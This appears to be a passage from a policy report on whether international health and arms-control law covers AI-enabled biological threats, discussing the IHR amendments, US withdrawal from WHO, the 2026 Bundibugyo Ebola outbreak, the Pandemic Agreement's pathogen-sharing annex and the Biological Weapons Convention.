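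If the finding is not an event, the government has no duty under Article 6 or Article 7. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* notes that other reporting requirements may apply when an event does not meet the criteria of Article 6. Under Article 8, for example, states should keep WHO informed about events they don't have to notify, but this too requires an event. Verification under Article 10 also requires an event, so if an AI developer wrote to WHO directly, WHO could not use that article to make a government confirm the developer's claim.

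Governments could still tell WHO voluntarily, and nothing in the articles on notification prevents this, but they would have to weigh the benefit against the secrecy that usually surrounds such findings. Each state also makes the first assessment of its own events, so a government that wanted to keep an AI warning secret could easily adopt the narrower definition.

The answer changes once a pathogen exists. If police learn that a user of an AI model has grown a dangerous virus in a laboratory, the virus creates a potential for disease before anyone catches it, even on a cautious interpretation of the Regulations. Officials who receive a warning about AI should therefore find out early whether it concerns only a model's ability or also a physical agent.

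### The 2024 amendments

Governments adopted a set of amendments to the IHR by consensus in June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the rules. The amendments entered into force for most states on 19 September 2025. They introduced a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that already constitutes a public health emergency of international concern. The disease must also meet four conditions:

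- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is likely to;
- it causes or threatens substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action across all parts of government and society.

An AI model's ability meets none of these conditions on its own. An outbreak caused with a model's help could meet all of them.

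States must now also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the country carries out the regulations. It can be the same office as the Focal Point or a separate one. The Focal Point handles urgent messages, while the Authority has to get ministries to work together. The amended text lets each government decide where to put the Authority, so a government could bring its AI institute into outbreak preparations without waiting for another change in the rules.

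Much of the negotiation was about fairness. During an international emergency, WHO must now help states obtain medicines, vaccines, tests and other health products according to need, and work to remove barriers to access. Other states agree to support this as far as their laws and resources allow. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism will identify sources of money, help poorer countries apply for them and try to raise more, but it does not require any government to contribute a particular sum. A committee of all the states will meet at least once every two years to help members follow the rules, but it cannot punish a state that fails to report.

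None of the amendments deals with AI, and none creates a procedure for deliberate misuse of biology. The provisions closest to digital technology are a requirement to address misinformation and disinformation about health risks and permission to issue digital vaccination certificates. Negotiators were responding mainly to COVID-19 and its disputes over late information and scarce vaccines. The separate Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, concerns preparedness and the sharing of pathogens and products.

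Some changes could still help with an AI-related outbreak. The old text allowed states to consult WHO about events that did not require notification, and allowed WHO to share information if a state refused to cooperate and the danger was great. The new text recommends both. It also requires governments to develop the capacity to prevent dangerous events as well as detect them.

The amendments had entered into force for 182 of 196 states, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). Four of the other 14 had until March 2026 to object because they had rejected an earlier set of amendments that shortened the deadlines. If they did not object, the new amendments would take effect for them in September 2026. The remaining ten included the United States. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time, so the count may have changed.

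### The United States outside WHO

The US government sent its rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025 (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, Reuters). According to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025), the secretaries of health and state argued that the amendments could interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy and did too little about political influence on WHO, especially from China. The WHO Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments were clear about national sovereignty and that WHO could not decide on lockdowns. The text supports him on the second point, since it defines WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding. The previous US administration had helped negotiate the amendments and welcomed them.

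The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump had ordered the withdrawal. WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* reported that the health department blamed WHO for declaring the COVID-19 emergency too late and for praising China despite evidence that China had suppressed information. A senior official said the United States had historically provided up to 25% of WHO's funding.

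That money has stopped, and the State Department has refused to pay what WHO considers outstanding. The effects began before the United States formally left. In February 2025, WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) noted that the United States had pledged a third of the funds for the worldwide mpox response, and that a pause in American support had made the response uncertain.

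The US withdrawal from WHO has probably reduced information sharing as well. The government recalled its staff and contractors from WHO and ended or suspended its role in WHO committees and technical working groups, according to Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026). Specialists can use such groups to discuss an odd laboratory result before anyone is ready to report it formally. The United States has instead signed health agreements with dozens of individual countries. Washington may get quick warnings through these agreements, but they don't automatically inform anyone else.

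It is less clear whether the IHR still apply to the United States. One view is that the version before the 2024 amendments still does, because the government rejected only the changes, and Article 64 allows states outside WHO to be parties. The State Department said in 2025 that the amendments would have bound the country despite its planned departure. The opposite view is that the United States had these duties as a member of WHO, and that they ended with its membership. Article 64 requires a non-member to notify its acceptance in order to join, which could mean that a departing member has to do the same. Neither the US government nor WHO appears to have resolved the question publicly.

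This uncertainty matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so an AI warning is more likely to come from the United States than from most other places. If an outbreak also began there, WHO might have to rely on voluntary messages from American officials, press reports, or notifications from countries that infected travellers had flown to.

### Bundibugyo virus disease in 2026

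An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how the rules work when the disease is natural and WHO and the government cooperate. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus?* (2026) reported that there were only eight confirmed cases in Ituri province at that point, but 246 suspected cases and about 80 suspected deaths. Two infected people had already travelled to Uganda's capital, Kampala.

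The declaration came early relative to the number of confirmed cases, but late given how many were suspected. Before laboratories identified the virus, it had evidently spread for some time in an area with little testing, armed conflict and many informal healthcare providers. At least four health workers had apparently died of the disease. In a richer country, two sick nurses and a negative test might have prompted an assessment weeks earlier.

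WHO issued its first recommendations on 22 May. By 26 August, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths in the country. By 17 November, WHO's counts had doubled to 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, and Kenya and Nigeria had also reported infections. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before the November count, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that health workers were still finding many patients too late or not at all.

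Uganda did much better than the Congo, although both countries faced the same virus under the same rules and the same declaration. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the committee praised Uganda's government for controlling transmission quickly, with no new cases since 16 July. It called the growth of the epidemic in the Congo a matter of "grave concern". WHO later named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, and an international declaration cannot remove that obstacle.

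There was also still no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus when WHO updated its recommendations in August. WHO did not grant a molecular test emergency listing until 2 July, more than six weeks after the declaration (WHO, 2026). The recommendations that followed the committee's November meeting still called for faster clinical trials, according to dpa-AFX's *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026).

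An outbreak of a modified pathogen could present similar problems, because existing tests might miss it and existing vaccines might not work. An AI warning that named the likely agent could save laboratories some time, but it would do little for a clinic without a test. The 24-hour notification deadline would not help if local staff took weeks to recognise the disease.

### Checking what countries can do

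Annex 1 of the IHR lists the core capacities every state must have, such as surveillance, laboratory analysis, emergency staff and round-the-clock communication. States normally have up to five years to develop them and can ask for extensions. They report their progress to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, and score themselves in an annual report.

Governments tend to rate their own capacities generously, so they can also invite a joint external evaluation, in which foreign experts assess those capacities together with the country's own officials. These evaluations are voluntary, according to *The International Health Regulations and the U.S* from KFF, an American health policy organisation. The United States completed one in 2016 and planned another by the end of 2024. Evaluations often lead to a national plan to correct the weaknesses the experts found, and the United States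 has helped other countries write theirs.

AI is not among the core capacities in Annex 1. The third edition of the evaluation tool dates from 2022, before governments had set up AI institutes, so its questions probably don't cover how a country would handle an AI warning. The tool does cover laboratory biosecurity and cooperation between health and security authorities. A country could therefore score well even if its Focal Point had never spoken to anyone who tests AI models.

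Evaluators could examine this under the current Regulations, because Annex 1 already requires a direct link between health officials and other relevant ministries at all hours. An evaluation team could ask the Focal Point who would call if the AI institute found a possible threat on a Saturday night, then ask the institute whether it has the Focal Point's number. A short exercise would test the arrangement better than a written answer, especially if the simulated warning involved no patients.

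## What would the WHO Pandemic Agreement add, and who may use pathogen data?

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would commit governments to do more to prevent outbreaks and to share vaccines and medicines, but it is not in force. The World Health Assembly adopted the text on 20 May 2025 and postponed its most disputed part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). PABS is the planned system for sharing pathogens, their genetic sequences and the products made from them. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, according to the resolution WHO (2025) published with the text.

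Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. Their ninth meeting, from 2 to 13 November, ended with the annex unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that three more rounds of talks were planned for January, February and March. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications, according to MyJoyOnline, so it may well not bind anyone until 2028 or later.

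The agreement's annex will determine who may use the data that countries share on dangerous pathogens, and on what terms. This matters for AI because developers train biological AI models on such data. Governments still disagree about whether users should have to give their names.

### Prevention and laboratory risk

Article 4 contains most of what the agreement would add on prevention, and it deals more with the causes of outbreaks than the IHR do. Each party would draw up plans covering areas such as infections passing from animals to people, early detection in local communities, routine vaccination and infection control in hospitals. Officials would also share disease surveillance results with other relevant sectors in their own country.

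The same list includes "laboratory biological risk management", which means training and good practice in biosafety and biosecurity, and the safe and secure transport of samples. Article 6 adds laboratory standards. Under Article 9, parties would promote faster research that complies with biosafety and biosecurity rules. All these duties are soft. A party would carry out Article 4 gradually, under its own law and as far as its resources allowed, so a poor country could comply while its laboratories remained badly protected.

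None of these articles mentions AI or the deliberate release of a pathogen. The preamble refers to the Biological Weapons Convention, but only "as relevant to the context of pandemic prevention, preparedness and response", and a preamble creates no duties. Article 4 lists "anthropogenic" (human-caused) factors among those that may increase pandemic risk. A lawyer could argue that this includes misuse of biology, but the word appears in a list with climate, hunger and poverty, and parties would only have to try to take such factors into account.

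The agreement uses the IHR definition of a pandemic emergency, so an AI warning with no patients would not trigger any action under it either. The parties could address AI later without amending the treaty, because Article 4 directs their governing conference to adopt non-binding guidelines on prevention and surveillance. For example, guidelines on laboratory security could cover AI agents that control laboratory equipment.

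Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, argues that the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments outside the PABS annex. The wording of Articles 4 to 9 largely supports this. That reliance helps explain why developing countries have held out for so long over the annex, which is their best chance of obtaining enforceable commitments.

### The UN declaration on pandemics

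The United Nations held a high-level meeting on pandemics on 25 September 2026. Governments had planned to approve a political declaration there by consensus, but the United States and a few other states objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, as allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* reported. The non-binding declaration welcomes the Pandemic Agreement and urges governments to finish the annex.

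The United Nations' 28 July draft of the declaration on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response (PPPR), *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), doesn't mention AI, biosafety, biosecurity or deliberate release. Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting* described most of the later changes as relatively minor, so the adopted version probably doesn't mention these topics either. A health ministry that wanted to include its country's AI institute in pandemic planning could cite the draft's general calls for cooperation across government, but the draft wouldn't require this.

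A coalition that had lobbied for a strong declaration complained that the declaration contained few measurable or time-bound commitments, according to allAfrica's *'Now Countries Must Make Good On Their Words'*. The declaration appears to contain no such commitments on biological risks from AI.

### How PABS would work

Suppose a national laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus in samples from pneumonia patients. Negotiators have come close to agreeing on what should happen next, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account of the September meeting for Third World Network:

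1. The country identifies the virus and assesses the risk.
2. It notifies WHO.
3. It makes samples and sequences available through designated laboratories and databases.
4. The samples and sequences carry a permanent identifier.

They have not agreed whether these steps would be legal duties. Many developing countries will not accept a duty to share unless they know what they will receive in return.

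Countries also disagree about when to report a pathogen. Many, particularly developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan reports that the European Union wants to prevent a government from keeping a discovery quiet because nobody is at immediate risk. Other countries want a risk assessment first, because scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote places where they pose no immediate danger to people.

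The system would cover "pathogens with pandemic potential", meaning those that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. The draft combines a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. Negotiators haven't settled whether variants of known pathogens should count under the criteria. If they don't, a deliberately altered virus might fall outside the system unless the original is on the list. Either way, a sequence that exists only as the output of an AI model would probably fall outside it, because the steps begin when a country detects a pathogen.

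The main proposals agree on much of how the system would work. In July, the Africa Group proposed a "federated" model and the European Union a "hybrid" one. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes both as relying on a network of existing laboratories coordinated by WHO. A national laboratory could send a virus to a specialised laboratory abroad after signing an agreement on its intended use, biosafety and onward transfer. Sequences would go into WHO-recognised databases that met common standards. An identifier would link each sequence to its original sample, so that others could see which country and laboratory it came from and where it went next.

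The two models differ mainly over control:

| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | The countries or regions that supply them | Existing laboratories and databases that accept shared rules |
| How users get access | An agreement with the national or regional body, and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO | Several routes with different conditions |
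| When users take on legal duties | Early, as a condition of access | Could depend on the user and the purpose |
| What the model puts first | Control by the supplying countries | Flexibility and wide participation |

In return for access, users would contribute money, vaccines, treatments and tests, or help through research partnerships and training. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, quotes the target that Article 12 sets for pandemic emergencies. Each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant products as it made them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. A company making 50 million vaccine doses a month would therefore aim to supply 10 million to WHO, at least 5 million of them free.

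The annex still has to define "participating manufacturer." Governments disagree about when benefits should begin. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but won't promise vaccines or medicines at that stage. The Bundibugyo epidemic shows why the supplying countries object, because WHO has declared it an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

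### Anonymous access or registered users

Developed countries want to let people use genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Many developing countries object that WHO can't collect anything from a company it can't identify. A manufacturer could download a sequence, design a vaccine and sell it without the supplying country ever finding out that its sequence was used.

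In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would link access to enforceable duties from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that strict contracts for every user would slow early research and burden small companies. According to Buder, they also warned that companies and scientists might bypass the system. A scientist with a deadline will probably use a database outside PABS if it has the same sequence.

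At the opening of the November meeting, Pakistan's delegate addressed this objection by saying that "availability somewhere" differs from timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The delegate argued that countries would share more readily if they could see what they received in return. This is plausible, because a government can stop others from downloading a sequence by withholding it.

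The Assembly has since made a purely voluntary system unlikely. When it extended the talks in May 2026, it told negotiators to develop legally binding contracts between users and WHO, but it did not decide who must sign or when. A possible compromise would let anyone use a sequence after a simple registration and require a full contract only from those developing a product. That would identify users with little burden on academic researchers, though it would still end anonymous access.

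### What AI developers take from the databases

Many biological AI models learn by predicting what comes next in a genetic sequence, and the training software adjusts them when they are wrong. Over a very large number of genomes, they learn which patterns occur in nature and which rarely do. They can then estimate whether a genetic change is likely to harm an organism, or generate a new sequence. A model trained on little data from one group of viruses will usually perform worse on that group.

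A vaccine designer may need only one sequence from a database, while someone training a model wants the whole collection. A rule for bulk downloads could therefore cover most model developers without affecting ordinary laboratory work. It would not restrict someone who already knew which pathogen they wanted and downloaded only that sequence.

Training also makes sequences harder to trace. A permanent identifier stays with a sequence when one laboratory passes it to another, but training turns thousands of sequences into the numbers that make up a model, which carry no identifiers. Nobody could reliably tell from the finished model which countries' samples had contributed to it. A contract would have to cover training explicitly, for instance by requiring developers to record which sequences they used and to test the model before release.

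Benefit-sharing has a similar gap. Article 12's production target applies to manufacturers of health products. A company that trained a model on shared sequences and sold access to it might make no vaccines, so it would have no production to share. Negotiators could require it to pay or to provide the model free to laboratories in the countries that supplied the sequences. If they don't, some of the commercial value of the data could go to companies that owe nothing in return.

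### The scientists' letter of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, a group of organisations and academics wrote to WHO's member states about these risks. Their letter, IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), argues that AI and cheap DNA synthesis have made access to sequences dangerous in itself, because somebody may no longer need a physical sample to make a pathogen. They considered the draft annex too weak because it referred only generally to existing laws and did not explicitly require users to identify themselves. Their five demands were that the annex should:

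- identify everyone who receives samples or sequences, and bind them by contract to minimum biosafety and biosecurity duties;
- require users to report to WHO any research that makes a pathogen more harmful or more likely to cause a pandemic;
- make laboratories and databases accountable to WHO's member states, with transparent records of access and use;
- require users to report laboratory accidents, infections acquired in laboratories and breaches of computer systems;
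- set up strong systems for tracking samples and data.

The signatories have a good case on basic security. They cite a 2019 review by Vinatzer and colleagues, who found that many genome databases let anyone use parts of them without logging in. Some offered anonymous bulk downloads, and none of those reviewed required two-factor authentication. Some databases may have improved since then.

Their evidence on AI is weaker. It includes a 2023 news report about a classroom exercise with chatbots, which can't show whether anyone could have carried out the work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit for beginners, is much better evidence. None of the five demands deals specifically with AI, so a developer could register, sign the contract and obey every laboratory safety rule, then release a model trained on the data for anyone to download.

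The 24 signatories were five scientific organisations, four individual academics and 15 civil society groups, although Third World Network's *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes them as more than two dozen scientific organisations and leading researchers. Third World Network itself signed, and it has long campaigned for binding contracts in PABS for reasons of fairness. The security arguments may still be right, but a negotiator would also want to hear them from people with no stake in benefit-sharing.

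### The case for open data

The best argument for open data is speed. In January 2020, scientists posted online the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and vaccine developers began work within days, before most of them had a sample. Others used the same sequence to design tests. Even a week spent checking users and negotiating contracts would have been a harmful delay, because infections were multiplying.

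Open databases also let in people whom officials would not think to invite. A graduate student in Nairobi may notice a mutation that a specialist in Geneva has missed, and an independent group may find an error in a published sequence. Every identity check deters some of these users, particularly those at institutions without lawyers or a recognised name. Openness is therefore fairer to scientists with few resources, because it helps them use the data. Many developing countries also appeal to equity, but in support of contracts that would help them get something in return for the data they supply.

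AI strengthens the case for broad access to pathogen data in some respects. A biological model trained without data on a family of viruses will be less useful for developing vaccines and drugs against that family. If only large companies and well-known universities could get the data, they would also have most of the defensive tools.

However, requiring users to register doesn't necessarily slow sharing. GISAID, a database that many countries used during the pandemic, required users to identify themselves and accept terms of use, and it still received millions of COVID-19 sequences. Some scientists complained about how it handled access and disputes. This suggests that a database with a simple login can support rapid sharing if its managers are fair and quick, but it isn't evidence that individually negotiated contracts can do the same.

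The signatories of the February letter point out that UNESCO's recommendation on open science requires governments to prevent or reduce harm from scientific applications. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats anonymity as a principle of open science, but it doesn't show whether a particular check would prevent enough harm to justify the delay.

### Where benefit-sharing and biosecurity need different checks

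Benefit-sharing and biosecurity both require someone to know who has the data, though for different reasons. A country seeking a share of vaccines and a police officer investigating an unexplained virus could use the same verified accounts, download records and rules on passing data to others. One registration system could serve both purposes, which would be cheaper than running two and easier for scientists to accept.

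After that, benefit-sharing and biosecurity have different needs. Benefit-sharing works best when many companies use the data, since more products mean more to share, while biosecurity may require limiting some data to a few users. A benefit-sharing contract is mainly for commercial users, so negotiators could reasonably exempt a university laboratory that sells nothing, but a security check would have to include it. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases might have passed an identity check easily.

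WHO can collect money or vaccines years after a download, but a security check must come before the download to be of much use. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company with factories and a reputation reason to keep to a contract, but it would not deter somebody planning an attack.

Storage could bring the two aims into conflict. The federated model would leave data with many countries and regions, some of which have little money for computer security. The February letter itself warns against relying on "fragmented, uneven safeguards" in individual states. A federated system could still be secure if every site met the same standard and outsiders tested each one, but somebody would have to pay for that. A central database would be easier to protect, but one break-in could expose much more.

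Negotiators could keep the two purposes separate within one system. Registration would identify each user, the PABS contract would set out what they owed, and a further review would apply to the small amount of especially dangerous data. Without that review, governments might think that a contract designed to secure vaccines had also dealt with misuse.

### Graded access and data left out of training

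Researchers have proposed "biosecurity data levels" to decide which data need the extra review. These resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories already use, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Controls would tighten in steps for data that could do more to give an AI model dangerous abilities. Users would have to register for data at the lower levels and get both themselves and their projects approved at the higher ones.

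Applying this to PABS would take some care because the system would cover only pathogens with pandemic potential, so grading by organism alone might put almost everything in the top levels. Grading by type of data would probably make more sense. A bare genome sequence from a patient is essential for making tests and vaccines, and laboratories around the world would soon obtain it from their own patients anyway. Detailed experimental results that link genetic changes to a pathogen's dangerous properties are rarer, and fewer people need them in the first days of an outbreak.

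A database could let approved researchers analyze the most sensitive data on its own computers without downloading it. The PABS models differ on whether users should be able to download raw data, so negotiators are already discussing part of this idea, though mainly out of concern for control and benefits.

Another approach is to leave some viruses out of a model's training data. Evo 2, a biological AI model that learns from DNA, was trained on viruses that infect bacteria but not on those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. Its developers reported that it performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as they had intended. This safeguard is inexpensive and does not require anyone to monitor users. But it also makes the model less useful to people working on vaccines against those viruses, and it depends on each developer choosing to do the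 same.

Exclusion is also easier to undo when a model is open. Anyone can download Evo 2, and other researchers later reported that further training could restore some of the missing ability. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can control further training, but outside scientists can't examine or adapt it as freely.

### How far limits can hold

Limits on data that are already public will restrict access only weakly. Scientists have copied the main sequence databases many times, and a new login requirement would not affect the copies. Databases in different countries also exchange their contents, so a rule in one country may only send users to another country's database. A government that tried to withdraw well-known virus genomes would inconvenience many researchers and probably stop few people determined to get them.

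Weak limits can still be useful. They may slow down people with little skill or patience, and a record of access could help investigators afterwards. Preparing data for training also takes work, so a raw sequence on an old server is less useful to a developer than a large, clean collection with experimental results attached. Makers of synthetic DNA provide a separate check when someone tries to turn a sequence into physical material.

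Controls would work best on unpublished data. For PABS, this would include sequences from the next outbreak, which laboratories would need most urgently. A workable annex would therefore need an emergency rule, agreed beforehand, for releasing basic sequences at once while officials reviewed access to more sensitive results. Governments would also have to decide who could invoke the rule. If every supplying country had to give permission separately, a laboratory trying to design a test might still be waiting while the virus spread.

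## What do the biological weapons treaty and related controls cover?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from making biological weapons by any method, including with an AI model's help. But the treaty has no inspectors and no rules for AI developers. A UN Security Council resolution and a group of exporting countries fill some of the gaps, mainly for physical goods. Governments will resume talks on strengthening the treaty in Geneva on 7 December 2026.

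### A ban defined by purpose

The BWC has 189 member states and 15 articles, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

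The article bans biological agents according to their purpose rather than by a fixed list, which would always lack the newest agents. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but keeping it for an attack would break the treaty. The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus designed with an AI model as well as one taken from a sick animal. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) concluded in *The INTENT Framework* that this definition can adapt to future technology.

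The drawback is that outsiders find it hard to establish a laboratory's purpose. Fluegel (2025) points out in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so a visitor cannot immediately tell which the staff intend to make.

How the treaty applies to AI models is less clear. A company does not design a general-purpose model to spread disease, so developing or selling one probably falls outside Article I. A government that trained a biological AI model specifically to design weapons would have a much weaker defence, because the treaty bans developing biological weapons, and designing them is part of developing them. The treaty binds states, so a company has to obey only the national laws that its government passes.

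### National laws, transfers and complaints

Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. A government could cite it in support of a law requiring AI developers to test their models or report suspected weapons work. But each government decides which measures are necessary, and some have yet to pass basic laws against biological weapons. In Africa, a project run by Britain, Canada, Italy and the United States helped 18 states with legislation and brought three new members into the treaty, according to the UK government's progress report *UK Biological Security Strategy* (July 2026).

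Article III bars states from transferring biological weapons or helping others to acquire them. A government that knowingly supplied an AI model to another country's weapons programme would probably breach it. A government that had merely failed to stop a company from releasing a model would be harder to accuse.

A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, but any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. Russia made the first Article VI complaint, in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for the proposed investigation.

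The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit and no independent body to settle accusations of violations, while the chemical weapons treaty has a permanent organisation with inspectors and laboratories. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden analysed samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine. Russia denies killing him. Because toxins fall under both treaties, the five countries presented their findings to the members of each.

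Suspicions raised by an AI company are even harder to pursue. Some of the users in Anthropic's September cases may have worked for state weapons programmes, as Andrew Weber believed. If so, Article I would apply to those states. But the treaty has no office that can investigate a company's findings, and Anthropic did not publish the countries' names, so no other government could base a complaint on the published account.

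Governments negotiated an inspection system from the 1990s until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Fluegel calls the present treaty "a gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings", but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the negotiations, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Both descriptions are fair, since few states are thought to have such weapons, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining.

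### What health ministries do under the treaty

Foreign ministries represent their countries at BWC meetings, but they depend on health officials for much of the information they submit. States are expected to exchange confidence-building reports each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, biodefence research and vaccine factories. Health ministries often hold the data on several of these. The forms do not cover AI models, but governments could add that information voluntarily. Many states send no report at all, and Britain is funding projects to increase the number and quality of reports.

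After a biological attack, health ministries would treat the victims and might need help from abroad. Article VII of the treaty obliges states to assist a member that requests it, if the Security Council decides that a breach has endangered that member. No state has ever invoked the article. A ministry with full hospitals could not realistically wait for the Council to agree on who was to blame, so it would probably turn first to WHO and friendly governments, which can help without such a decision. *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a study led by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs with American support, traces the attempts since 2023 to turn the article into a working procedure.

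Health ministries also have an interest in Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. For many developing countries, this is the main practical benefit of membership. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state decides for itself what the article covers and whether it has complied. A country could cite Article X when asking for AI tools that help its laboratories identify diseases, but it could not force anyone to supply them.

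### Investigating a suspected attack

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological or chemical weapons without a Security Council vote. Any UN member state can report an allegation. The Secretary-General then decides whether to send a team, drawing on a roster of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team collects samples, examines patients, interviews witnesses and reports its findings.

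The mechanism has no permanent inspectors, and a team needs the cooperation of the country it wants to visit. Investigators have used it in recent decades only for alleged chemical attacks, most prominently in Syria in 2013, so nobody knows how well it would work in an epidemic. Britain helps to fund the mechanism and plans to train more of its experts and recruit from regions with few experts on its roster.

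WHO agreed in 2011 to support these investigations with technical advice, staff and equipment when the Secretary-General asks. WHO staff supported the team in Syria. Local doctors may be just as important if they keep samples that investigators will need weeks later. WHO has to keep this work separate from its ordinary outbreak response to protect its neutrality.

A warning that an AI model is dangerous would not start an investigation on its own, because the mechanism deals only with alleged use of biological weapons. After an attack, a developer's records might help show what a suspect had planned. Investigators could ask for the records but could not force the developer to hand them over, and they would probably need help from the government of the country where the developer was based.

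### The Working Group on strengthening the treaty

In 2022, the treaty's members set up a Working Group to end a deadlock that had lasted since the failure of the inspection talks. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists its seven areas:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
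- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
- organisation, institutions and money.

The group must also recommend how to establish two permanent mechanisms, one to advise on science and technology and the other to organise cooperation under Article X. Delegates have kept the texts on the two closely parallel, probably as a bargain between countries that care mainly about controlling dangerous technology and those that care mainly about obtaining useful technology.

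AI is most likely to enter the treaty's work through the science mechanism. In February 2024, experts from all five UN regional groups simulated a meeting of such a body in Trieste and chose AI as their subject (InterAcademy Partnership, *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body*, 2024). The current design has a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) records a decision in February to limit the committee to 25 members. States would nominate the experts, who would serve as individuals rather than government representatives.

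In August, negotiators agreed that the Review Group should report to states every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference. They also agreed that temporary working groups could study particular subjects. A government could therefore nominate someone from its AI institute, and a temporary group could examine what current models do in biology. This would give diplomats better information, but annual reporting would be far too slow for passing on an AI warning.

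At the start of the August session, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports of viruses designed with AI and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to understand and control them. The session then went badly for a day because several delegates refused to confirm many paragraphs that had been provisionally accepted in informal talks. Meyer told delegates to go home and decide whether they wanted to be serious.

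Work sped up after that, mostly in small private meetings. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The remaining passages include some of the oldest disputes in the treaty's history, so the high percentage is only partly reassuring.

| Subject | What delegates disagreed about | Position after the August session |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers and sanctions | Importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences; exporting countries want to keep the final decision | Some text agreed, some still open |
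| Money for cooperation | Whether donors that are not states parties, such as the EU, may contribute; the United States objected | Open |
| Verification | What a future group may discuss, and whether its results could be legally binding | Almost all of the topics for discussion agreed |
| Decision-making | How far the new bodies must work by consensus, and what the annual meeting of members should do | Chair had set both questions aside |
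| Confidence-building reports | How to balance changes to the reports with other voluntary measures | Agreed |

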